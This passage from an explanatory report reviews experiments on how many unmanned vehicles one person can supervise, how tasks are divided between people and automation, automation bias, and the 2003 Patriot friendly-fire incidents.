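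Crandall and colleagues thought neglect time and interaction time were useful but too crude to predict much of what happens in a real team. Their model uses records of how long people took to choose a vehicle, which one they chose, and what it did during and after the interaction. A computer then replays these records in new combinations thousands of times.

In a test of the model, 64 people directed simulated vehicles around a building that would blow up after eight minutes. Their aim was to bring out as many objects as possible without leaving any vehicles behind. To pick up an object, they had to find an American city on a map, which stood in for interpreting a camera image. Everyone did the task with two, four, six and eight vehicles.

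A quarter of the participants had no extra help. Another quarter had software that suggested two cities and was right 70 to 75% of the time. In the third group, an idle vehicle chose its own destination and set off after 15 seconds unless the participant objected, an arrangement called management by exception. The last group had both aids.

As their teams grew from two vehicles to six, people collected more objects but also lost more vehicles. Teams of eight brought no clear improvement over six in the number of objects collected. Whether six was too many therefore depends on the price of a vehicle. A commander with $500 drones might accept the extra losses, but one with a handful of armed jets would not.

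Crandall and colleagues built the model using only data from the group that had no aids, then predicted how many objects the other groups would collect and how many vehicles they would lose. After a correction for the model's known errors, 22 of the 24 predictions fell within the margin of error of the real results. The model also predicted that the two aids together would raise the score by 16% with two vehicles and 59% with eight, which makes sense because people need more help when they have more to do.

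One of the model's two wrong predictions was that people with two self-directing vehicles would lose fewer of them, when in fact they lost more. Crandall and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that people trusted the automation too much. A model that leaves out trust can't predict this effect, which may matter more in a real mission than in a game.

The vehicles in this test worked independently and people dealt with them one at a time, so the results support careful modelling of attention for that kind of work. They don't support the simple fan-out formula, which the researchers had set out to improve on, and they don't apply to swarms.

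### Four ScanEagles in trouble

Nothing broke down in that building, but *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021) examined how operators handle failures. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, operators managed four simulated ScanEagles, which are small reconnaissance drones. In one scenario, all four engines failed. In another, two engines failed while the other two aircraft climbed out of control, so the operator had to choose between recovering an aircraft and keeping it out of forbidden airspace.

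Five of the six operators violated airspace when controlling more than one aircraft. Some aircraft collided, and operators misdiagnosed some faults and never noticed others. They said they struggled to handle two or more errors at once and to avoid tunnel vision. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were already larger with two aircraft than with one. McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft each.

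An emergency cuts an aircraft's neglect time in the formula to almost nothing, and these scenarios did that to several aircraft at once. Four aircraft seldom have engine failures on the same day, but bad fuel, icing or jamming can affect a whole group. A commander who gives one person four aircraft is assuming that this won't happen. With only six participants, the study can't show how often that assumption would fail, but it does show that the number of aircraft one person can control in normal conditions can be far too many when several have emergencies together.

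### Fifteen aircraft, or two

The number of aircraft one person can control also depends on the person's task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested this with experienced military drone crews in a simulated control room. Five people only checked whether each aircraft's systems were healthy, while another ten used the aircraft's cameras to carry out a mission.

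| The person's job | Aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check readings against a paper list | 5 | Five minutes to check each aircraft; exhausting within an hour |
| Watch one coloured health indicator per aircraft | Up to 20 | People managed 15 to 17 |
| Watch the indicators and use graphs to find the cause of a fault | Up to 20 | People managed 10 |
| Follow one moving vehicle | 2, flying as a linked pair | Kept the target locked 42% of the time, against 31% with one aircraft |
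| Guard a building, follow a suspect and scan the shoreline | 3 | Seven of ten people quit before the end |

The figure of 15 drones per person in this work comes from experienced soldiers who weren't using the drones for anything, so it doesn't show how many one person can control on a mission. Soldiers with similar experience mostly gave up on a four-minute mission with three. A better tool doesn't always raise fan-out. The graphs made it much quicker to find the cause of a fault, but people then spent so much time looking for causes that they could watch fewer aircraft.

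The linked pair did better than a single aircraft partly because the person had to control only one camera, while the second aircraft positioned itself relative to the first. People also figured out on their own that one camera could take a wide view while the other zoomed in. This supports the advocates' view that software can make extra vehicles useful, though the evidence comes from two aircraft following one car, not from a swarm.

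### Adding people

In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested teams of three people controlling nine vehicles in a simulated rescue operation. Each team had to scout 16 unknown contacts and then send either aid or an armed vehicle. Teams in which each person controlled one vehicle of every type were slower overall than teams in which each person controlled a single type.

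Much of the trouble was duplicated work. In a typical session, mixed teams had about 17 clashes in which two vehicles went to the same contact, compared with about 10 in the specialist teams. At one point, a team with nominally three vehicles per person was using only four of its nine vehicles while a contact waited for someone to deal with it. One member had sent vehicles to four contacts in a row that teammates had already claimed.

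A second experiment with 24 mixed teams tested two simple remedies. When somebody claimed a contact, its symbol on the map shrank and turned white, and a list showed the contacts that nobody had claimed. With both aids, the average time to deal with a contact fell from 292 seconds to 242. People sent about five chat messages per session instead of 14, and they rated their workload at about 46 out of 100, down from 50. The drop in workload is small, but a 17% cut in time is impressive for such minor changes to the display.

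Porat and colleagues also found that three people controlling three aircraft missed 1% of the vehicles leaving a building, compared with 3% for one person controlling three. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the lone operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the job instead of three and a half. Only the lone operators had special tools for steering the cameras, so the comparison is a little unfair to the teams. With four aircraft, lone operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth.

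### Swarms of a hundred

The best evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It aimed to equip infantry in cities with swarms of up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots. In its final field experiment, at Fort Campbell in late 2021, one person commanded a swarm of 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones.

The commander called plays for groups of vehicles and left the driving to software, so the swarm needed far fewer instructions than 160 separate vehicles would. Researchers estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors and found that it often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions.

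This achievement shows that one person can direct more than a handful of vehicles. But the vehicles were small and cheap, so losing some mattered little. Other people on the range set them out and changed their batteries. The commander could also ignore most of the swarm most of the time, which would be reckless with 160 armed aircraft.

Simulations produce even larger figures. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report that their software coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This result alone doesn't show how many aircraft one person could supervise.

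### Drone wingmen

Fighter pilots have less attention to spare than swarm commanders because they also have to fly and fight. Proposals range from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The F-22 test in October used one drone, but it isn't clear how many the US Air Force now expects a pilot to manage.

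Under the formula, each drone must manage without help for much longer if the pilot controls eight rather than three. Suppose a drone needs 20 seconds of attention at a time and the pilot can spare only half of each minute, so each interaction takes 40 seconds. With three drones, each must manage alone for 2 × 40 = 80 seconds. With eight, each must manage alone for 7 × 40 = 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes, during an air battle. The drones would have to make most of their tactical decisions themselves, and it is unclear what the pilot would still be supervising.

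On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on training and simulation that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming the service's operators. He warned that connecting everything risked "drowning people in the data". He wanted a pilot's choices to be as simple as using a phone, however complicated the machinery behind them.

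Cropsey was giving an opinion, not experimental results, but his office buys these aircraft, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem. His warning also points to workload that the formula leaves out. Even a drone that needs no help adds to the pilot's workload, because its sensors keep sending information that a person or a machine has to sort.

### Crews in Ukraine

Ukraine has the strongest reason to increase the number of vehicles one person can control, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. It also has the most combat experience, but most of the published figures come from companies or officials with something to promote.

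The software company Swarmer is the best-known example. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes a night attack in which one drone scouted a Russian position and two others autonomously timed their bomb drops. The crew was a planner, a navigator and a drone operator, compared with the nine people an ordinary mission would have needed. Swarmer's founder told Defense One (2025) that soldiers had used the software in more than 70,000 operations.

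In that attack, the software cut the crew from nine people to three, but there were still as many people as drones, and no one ran several drones alone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that up to 690 units could connect to Swarmer's system at once, a limit the company could raise. That figure doesn't show how many drones a crew has flown.

Heavy bomber drones, whose targets may be 35 to 60 kilometres away, allow a much better ratio. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns up to five bombers to one pilot. The drones fly themselves for more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

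With 50 minutes of neglect time and, say, four minutes of interaction, the fan-out would be 50 / 4 + 1 = 13.5, so five bombers looks modest. But if all five reached their targets together, the last would have to circle for 16 minutes, quite possibly under fire, while the pilot dealt with the others. None would have to wait if they arrived at least four minutes apart.

Cargo drones work in a similar way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes drones that take off one after another and fly without GPS along routes the software plans. One person switches between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes. The ministry says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system, but it doesn't say how many drones each person controls or how many the battalion lost. More drones or better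 weather that month could also explain the increase.

Both jobs involve long, dull flights with short periods that need a person, so they are close to ideal for one person controlling many vehicles. They provide little evidence about how many vehicles one person could control in a dogfight or a search of a village. Automation can also move the work elsewhere. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, told the outlet Oboronka that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

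### What a useful trial would report

Most of the published numbers can't settle the dispute because they show how many vehicles were controlled but not what went wrong. For example, a unit that reports doubling its deliveries has made a great advance if its losses did not rise, but the gain may not justify the losses if it lost four times as many drones.

A better trial would give the same people one, two, four and eight vehicles, with the same mission each time. It would include surprise faults, some affecting several vehicles at once, and last long enough for people to get tired or bored. The researchers would report the longest time any vehicle waited for help, since an average can hide a long wait that ended in a crash. They would also report errors that nobody noticed, the person's workload, and everyone else who kept the vehicles running, including the people who changed the batteries.

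The results of the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition could provide this kind of evidence once published. If one person could control eight vehicles in such a trial with no more losses per vehicle than with two, and still have time to spare, the advocates would be right about that job. If losses rose sharply at three or four vehicles even with the best software available, the military would be better off training more people.

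## Experiments comparing ways of dividing tasks

How many vehicles one person can control depends partly on who divides up the work. Some researchers want the person to assign tasks as they come up, and others would fix everyone's role beforehand. Others want the machine to share in the decision by negotiating with the person.

Each approach has plausible arguments behind it, so choosing between them requires giving people the same mission under different rules and comparing how well they do. In 2019, Elizabeth Frost of the US Air Force Research Laboratory compared delegation with fixed roles in this way.

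### Delegation against fixed roles

Frost had 24 people defend a simulated military base by calling plays from the IMPACT control station. Each participant had a teammate with a separate set of vehicles. In half the missions, the participant was in charge and delegated tasks to the teammate. In the other half, both had preassigned roles and knew their tasks from the start.

Each of the 24 participants completed four 30-minute missions, one for each combination of the two arrangements and two levels of complexity. Twelve participants worked with a human teammate, and the other twelve worked with what they believed was autonomous software.

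Preassigned roles improved every measure of team performance and lowered workload. Delegation failed, much as critics of adaptable automation would expect, because overloaded participants delegated tasks that the teammate couldn't do, and the teammate sent them back.

Suppose the guard needs 15 seconds to choose a task and explain it to a teammate, and one task in four comes back to the guard, which takes another 20 seconds. Delegating then takes 15 + 0.25 × 20 = 20 seconds on average. This saves the guard 100 seconds on a two-minute task but loses 5 seconds on a task the guard could finish in 15, and a busy guard will have trouble telling which tasks are worth delegating.

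The screen may have made delegation harder than necessary. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes the task list that participants used. They liked its overall look and feel, rating it 4.38 out of 5. But only the style of line around each icon showed who had each task, and participants had to open another window to check a task's progress. They asked to see both at a glance. These flaws would probably hurt someone who was handing out tasks more than someone whose tasks were fixed, so a better screen might narrow the gap between the two arrangements.

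Frost and colleagues redesigned the list, giving each person's tasks a separate column and each task a small progress bar. They planned to compare it with the old one, and to explore letting one operator borrow another's vehicle for a set time or a particular task. Borrowing would bring the system closer to negotiation, since the other operator could presumably refuse.

### A hidden person in place of the software

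The experimenters fixed the roles instead of letting the participant and the teammate work them out, so the result supports allocation by a third party more directly than it supports negotiation. Frost called the preassigned roles a teaming approach, which makes the result sound like evidence for collaboration.

It may also make third parties look slightly better at assigning roles than they are. Experimenters who write both the missions and the roles can make sure that they fit, but a security manager can't. Frost's finding held at both levels of mission complexity, but that doesn't show it would hold for missions that the roles don't suit.

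A hidden person played the autonomous teammate, a common method when the software doesn't exist yet. A person can make sense of a vague request and notice that a task is impossible, which the software of 2019 might well have failed to do. So although teams did about equally well with either kind of teammate, the result shows little about how well real software would have done. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

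Participants exchanged more messages with a teammate they knew to be human than with the hidden person, and rated the known human higher for trust and reliability. Since both teammates were people, much of this difference may come from how they were labelled, unless the hidden person's replies were also more limited.

### Editing a planner's work

Fixed roles are less useful when the work depends on where moving targets turn up. In 2011, Cummings, How and colleagues studied such a mission in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. One person and four simulated vehicles (a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, a crewless boat and an armed drone) searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones.

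The person decided which tasks belonged in the plan, for instance by asking for a search of a neglected corner of the map. The vehicles then divided the tasks by auction, each bidding according to how much a task would add to the value of its own schedule. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second. The person had to approve each new plan before it took effect, but never told a particular vehicle what to do.

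The person could also drag an extra task into a proposed plan. If the vehicles lacked the time or fuel, or had more important work, the software took it back out and the person could try another. This exchange comes closer to negotiation than anything in Frost's experiment.

Thirty-one people each did three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. For comparison, a "perfectly obedient" operator did 27 sessions, accepting every plan unchanged and never adding a search.

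Only nine of the 31 reliably looked at the new plans when prompted, and Cummings and colleagues compared just these nine with the obedient operator. The nine changed about 30% of the plans. They found over 20% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompting rate, and as many as 50% more. They also searched up to 30% more of the area when prompted every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when prompted every 120 seconds.

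People made no measurable difference to tracking, because the software already tracked known targets 79 to 99% of the time. They also didn't increase the number of hostile targets destroyed. A person had to approve each shot in any case, and the software was good at keeping the armed drone in position.

People probably helped with searching because each vehicle's software planned only four waypoints ahead, so the vehicle tended to keep searching nearby. The software planned no further because the computing needed grew exponentially with the length of the path. A person could see that no vehicle had searched the far side of the map. A modern computer could plan further ahead, which would probably shrink the 50% advantage, but the person might still know something about the targets that the map doesn't show.

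### How often to ask

Prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or five times in a ten-minute session. People searched less area and found fewer targets with a prompt every 30 seconds than with one every 120. There was no clear difference between 45 and 120 seconds.

This suggests that a system should prompt its operator no more than about once every 45 seconds in a mission like this one. The evidence is thin, because comparisons between pairs of prompting rates showed differences but the overall statistical test found no clear effect of the rate. Overload doesn't seem to explain the differences. The nine participants were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance suffers, and that share didn't change clearly with the prompting rate.

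Long intervals between plans can also delay tasks, and a measure of the area covered can hide the delay. With the obedient operator, the vehicles covered more ground when plans came less often, apparently because they kept searching while new tracking and attack tasks waited for the next plan.

Outside the experiment, the system was meant to prompt the person only when a new plan scored at least 10% better than the current one. That seems more sensible than prompting at fixed intervals, because a guard has little reason to review a plan that saves only two seconds.

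The choice of nine people from 31 limits what the experiment can show. The other 22 ignored the planner or cooperated only some of the time, and did worse. The system is meant for soldiers, but none of the nine had served in the military, and the participants who had served disliked unmanned vehicles. The nine also played more video games than average. A willing user might achieve the 50% gain, but a military that gave the system to everyone should expect less.

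The experiment also had no group in which a person assigned each task to a vehicle, so it doesn't compare editing a planner's work with delegation. It does show that editing the work can be better than approving it blindly.

### When a robot assigns the jobs

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) did make that comparison in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, though with Lego instead of vehicles. They set up a small factory-like team of a participant, a robot that could only fetch parts, and a laboratory assistant who could both fetch and build. The team had to fetch and build eight kits, so there were 16 jobs to assign.

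Twenty-four people each worked under three arrangements: assigning all the jobs themselves, choosing only their own and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot assign everything. The robot's scheduling software set the order of the jobs in all three. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Who assigned the jobs | Scheduling | Doing the jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
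| The participant chose their own; the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The robot's software saved time mainly by scheduling faster, though its schedules were also better. Of the 347 seconds it saved compared with the participant, 285 came from faster scheduling and 62 from a better schedule. If people could have scheduled as quickly as the software, their teams would have been only about 11% slower.

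Participants preferred to let the robot assign everything, and they were more willing to work with it again when it did. Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like the middle arrangement best, on the theory that workers want some say in what they do. One participant wrote that planning for three agents "was a headache for me", but another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". A few wanted the robot to assign the jobs but let them overrule it.

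People who chose their own jobs also took on too much, giving themselves about 12% more work than they had when the robot assigned everything. A guard who did this with vehicles would end up flying one by hand while three others waited for instructions.

Gombolay and colleagues then replaced the robot with a human co-leader for another 24 people. The co-leader pretended to work out the schedule with pen and paper, while an experimenter ran the same software out of sight. This was the reverse of Frost's setup, in which a person played the part of the software.

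Participants trusted the human co-leader more and felt better understood, which matches Frost's result. They also shared work differently with a human, taking about 11% less than the software would have given them when they chose their own jobs. Many seem to have been willing to leave a person work that they wouldn't leave to a robot. Giving the co-leader more authority also changed people's opinion of a human much less than their opinion of a robot.

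The Lego task suited the software very well because the researchers had timed everyone beforehand, no jobs appeared halfway through, and nobody had information that the software lacked. People assigned all the jobs only once, on paper, and might have become much faster with practice. At the depot, a schedule produced quickly could still be wrong if it left out the truck at the south gate.

### Four ways to label a soldier

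People and machines can also share a single decision, such as whether a soldier is a friend or an enemy. In 2022, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, varied how much of that decision software made. Their 41 participants monitored four simulated drones looking for soldiers and then chose a safe route for a convoy. Each person did a five-minute mission under each of four rules:

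- Manual: the software found a target, and the person labelled it as friendly, enemy or neutral.
- Advice: the software also suggested a label, but the person still had to select one.
- Consent: the software selected the label, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- Veto: the software selected and confirmed the label, and the person could correct it afterwards.

The veto rule is closest to level 7 of the ten-level scale, since the software acted without a countdown.

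| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Effectiveness rating (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The researchers made the software miss two targets in each mission and mislabel two more, so it would have got about 84% right by itself. People who did all the labelling were no more accurate. With consent, the person and the software together did about five percentage points better than the software would have alone.

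Advice barely helped, although it gave people the same labels as consent did. With about two dozen targets in five minutes, people had to handle one roughly every 12 seconds, and the preselected label saved a step each time. The wording may also have mattered, because the software reported what a drone "thinks" a target is under the advice rule, which may have led people to second-guess it, but reported that the drone had marked the target under the consent rule.

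Veto was nearly as accurate as consent and no more tiring, but people left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected than under the other rules, and found fewer of the targets the software had missed. Some people also disliked having to review decisions the software had already made. The route results point the same way, but they include only seven wrong choices in 164 missions, which is too few to rely on.

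Rebensky and colleagues dropped six participants because their trust scores, or the number of pictures they took by hand, were far from the average. This is a questionable choice in a study of trust, because designers need to know about the people most likely to rely on the software too much or too little. Most of the remaining participants were young, and more than half had never used a drone.

The experiment compares four ways of dividing one decision, all fixed by the researchers. A security manager could use the results to choose a rule for labelling shapes at the fence, but not to decide whether a guard and an aircraft should be free to change that rule during the night.

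### A ground vehicle that stops and asks

The rule could also depend on whether the machine runs into trouble. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) had 33 people watch videos of a ground vehicle making deliveries. A drone flew about ten seconds ahead and sent back pictures of the road.

In one mission the vehicle made every decision, and the person could only watch. In the other it stopped at possible obstacles and prompted the person to choose whether it should continue or hand over control. The drone's picture sometimes matched the one from the vehicle's own camera. At other times the drone's picture showed a truck or fallen logs blocking the road, while the vehicle's camera showed that the way was clear.

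People felt more responsible for the mission when the vehicle asked them, rating their responsibility at 3.85 out of 7 compared with 2.94. Their mental workload hardly changed, at 6.3 out of 20 compared with 6.5. They took over in 32% of cases when the pictures conflicted and in 8% when the pictures agreed. None of the takeovers was necessary because the road was always clear, but caution was understandable when one of the two cameras showed a truck.

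Although the drone's picture was wrong half the time, all but about three participants wanted to keep it. Most of them valued being able to see what might be coming. Several participants were confused about how old the pictures were, and Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference on the screen. A guard at the depot might likewise accept some false alarms from an aircraft scouting ahead, but would probably need to know how old its pictures were.

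People rated the system as less reliable when it asked for help (4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.1), possibly in part because those videos ended as soon as the person decided, before showing the outcome. In the other mission, they saw the vehicle drive through safely.

The workload result is weak evidence for asking. Taking over added no work for the participants, because they never had to drive, and each mission lasted only about ten minutes with nothing else to do. The decision-time result is even weaker evidence. People took no longer to decide when the pictures conflicted, but a production error made most of the videos show the drone's earlier picture several seconds before the request appeared, so people could start deciding before timing began.

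### Why the results differ

People did better when software gave them a complete proposal that they could change, as in the planner experiment and under the consent rule, than when they had to divide up the work from scratch. Starting from scratch, Frost's participants handed over tasks that later came back to them, and Gombolay's spent more than five minutes dividing the tasks by hand. Changing a proposal takes much less time than making one, and it lets people concentrate on the parts they know about.

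The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether a person's changes improve the plan. Those changes helped a lot in the search for moving targets, while the Lego teams did best when people left the assignments alone. This is probably because the Lego scheduler had every fact it needed, while the search planner couldn't plan beyond the next four waypoints. A designer at the depot could therefore ask how often the guard has relevant information that the software lacks. This may be almost never on a quiet night of deer alarms, but every few minutes on a night with deliveries, building work and a broken sensor.

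People's preferences differed too. Gombolay's participants were happy for the robot to tell them which kit to fetch, while Rebensky's rated consent above a rule that let the software confirm its own labels. Fetching the wrong kit wastes a minute or two, but labelling an enemy as a friend could send a simulated convoy into an ambush. The Lego study doesn't show that people will gladly give up control of decisions that matter more.

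Fixed roles have the clearest support, because Frost compared them directly with delegation and found them better on every measure. The three-person rescue teams that shared nine vehicles were also faster when each person controlled one type of vehicle. But fixed roles make it harder to shift work away from someone who has too much. Frost's 30-minute missions may not have strained one role enough to show this, but a fire at one end of a depot and an intruder at the other would.

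### The missing test of negotiation

None of these experiments tested whether negotiating over tasks is better than the alternatives. In Frost's experiment, a person pretending to be software sent tasks back. In the planner experiment, the software could turn down a task, but the researchers never compared it with a version that couldn't. The trial of the household robot MICoBot didn't answer the question either, because both of its robots could talk.

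A proper test would use real software on one control station and have the same people try four ways of dividing tasks. The person would delegate tasks, follow roles fixed in advance, accept a planner's assignments, or negotiate. When negotiating, either the person or the drone could propose a task, refuse it with a reason, make a counter-offer or hand it back. Everyone would need a few hours of practice first, because people already know how to give orders but would have to learn how to negotiate with a drone.

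It would also need a fifth rule, under which the software shows the same reasons but can't refuse anything. Suppose aircraft 1 declines a flight because its battery is low. The guard may benefit from the refusal, or just from learning that the battery is low. If teams did just as well with the information alone, designers could put a battery gauge on the screen and leave out the negotiation.

Some missions should suit the fixed roles and others should not. The unsuitable missions would include some where only the guard has certain information, such as that a delivery is due, and some where only the software does, such as that a motor is overheating. The researchers would time every exchange and count the tasks that both the guard and the software took, as well as those that neither did.

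Fixed roles would probably work better in the missions they were designed for, because nobody would spend time negotiating. Negotiation would have to make up that time in the other missions. If it took 15 seconds per alarm and saved two minutes whenever the fixed roles were wrong, it would save time overall only if they were wrong more than one time in eight. At a depot where they are wrong one time in twenty, the guard should follow the fixed roles and negotiate only when something looks odd.

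## Taking over from the machine, and responsibility when it fails

A guard who follows fixed roles and negotiates only when something looks odd has to spot the oddity first. Supervisors of automated machines have to do the same, often with only seconds to act, and people disagree about whether they can.

According to Nahavandi's *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (2017), supporters have in mind a supervisor who can veto, stop or override the machine if it fails. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, has an abort button for this purpose. This arrangement keeps the machine's speed while leaving a person to handle whatever its designers didn't foresee.

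Critics think this arrangement leaves people less able to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people get little practice at a job once a machine does it, but still have to do it when the machine fails. Writing for a NATO group on unmanned vehicles, Draper, Reising and Taylor warn in *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (2006) that operators can become almost completely cut off from the process they are meant to supervise. They add that any abnormal situation will overload operators who rely almost fully on the automation.

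### Four steps against the clock

To take over, a person has to detect the fault, understand it, choose a response and regain control. Each step is slower for someone who has only been watching. A vehicle with a dead obstacle sensor drives as smoothly as one with a working sensor, so there may be nothing to detect until it is nearly too late. The person must then work out what the machine was doing, which someone steering it would already know. Hurrying makes the choice worse. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they didn't use all the available cues. Finally, the person has to find the right control and wait for the link.

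Suppose the obstacle sensor on the depot's ground vehicle has failed. The vehicle is approaching the public gate at 3 metres a second when a delivery driver steps out 15 metres ahead, so it will reach the driver in five seconds. The times below are invented.

| Step | Guard is watching this vehicle | Guard is watching another screen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that it isn't slowing down | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
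| Understand why | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Choose to stop it | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Press stop, and wait for the link and brakes | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 3.5 s | 8.5 s |

The guard can prevent the accident only if already watching the right vehicle. If the guard's attention is spread evenly over four vehicles, the chance of that is one in four. Training might cut the time in the right-hand column by a second, but the guard would still be too late. Halving the vehicle's speed near the gate would give the guard ten seconds, which is enough whether or not the guard is already watching that vehicle. Whoever sets the speed limit therefore has more influence over this accident than the guard does.

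People can also fail to intervene in time when they have much longer to act. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to the investigation quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship was crewed, so the incident is only indirect evidence about unmanned vehicles. A senior officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* blamed the misidentification partly on the cruiser's lack of recent training with the rest of its group, which faster reactions would not have fixed.

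### When the telerobot's automation failed

In 2000, David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley tested what supervisors gain and lose at different levels of automation, using a simulated telerobot (a remotely controlled robot) that handled nuclear materials. The automation sometimes failed, and participants had to continue under manual control.

Higher levels of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. After it failed, people coped better if they had been working at a level that kept them involved in controlling the robot. These results give some support to both sides of the dispute, and which matters more depends on how often the machine fails and how serious the failures are. A higher level that saves 10 seconds on each task but adds 200 seconds to each failure saves time overall unless it fails more than about once in 20 tasks, but this calculation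 doesn't help when a failure could kill someone.

An earlier experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris suggests why involvement helps. People who had relied on a fully automated decision aid still perceived the information in front of them but understood it less well, so a bigger or brighter display would probably not have solved the problem.

A supervisor may also fail to take over because the software seems right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without looking hard enough for evidence against them. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which an automated aid helped people diagnose faults and left them more attention for messages. But about half followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong, and people who had used the most automated version were worse at returning to manual control. The experimenters recommended medium levels of automation where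 people need to keep their manual skills.

More recent work has found the same bias in military tasks, including the 2022 soldier-labelling experiment, where people left more of the software's mistakes uncorrected under the veto rule. In a much larger test, reported by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with or without advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the study compared people with different levels of knowledge instead of training anyone. Even so, the results give armies reason to worry that a two-day course could make drone supervisors more prone to automation bias.

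### The Tornado, March 2003

The US Army's Patriot system illustrates these problems in war. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its computer classifies what the radar detects. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the crew authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it, which is management by exception. Patriot therefore waits for confirmation only in semi-automatic mode, although Nahavandi lists it as a system that always does.

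During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft, though nobody was hurt.

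The first loss was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired.

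The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. Allied aircraft used two identification codes, one encrypted and one not, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes into the battery. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed it.

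The crew could change even less. Someone else had written the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. It was based on the many types found worldwide, and a narrower one based on Iraq's known weapons would have been safer. The crew could have held their fire, and this would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile.

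### The F/A-18, eleven days later

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile near Karbala. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, the tactical director, wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But a subordinate battery was in automatic mode, so its computer engaged the track as soon as a launcher became available. There was no missile to hit, and Hawley believes the interceptor's own seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

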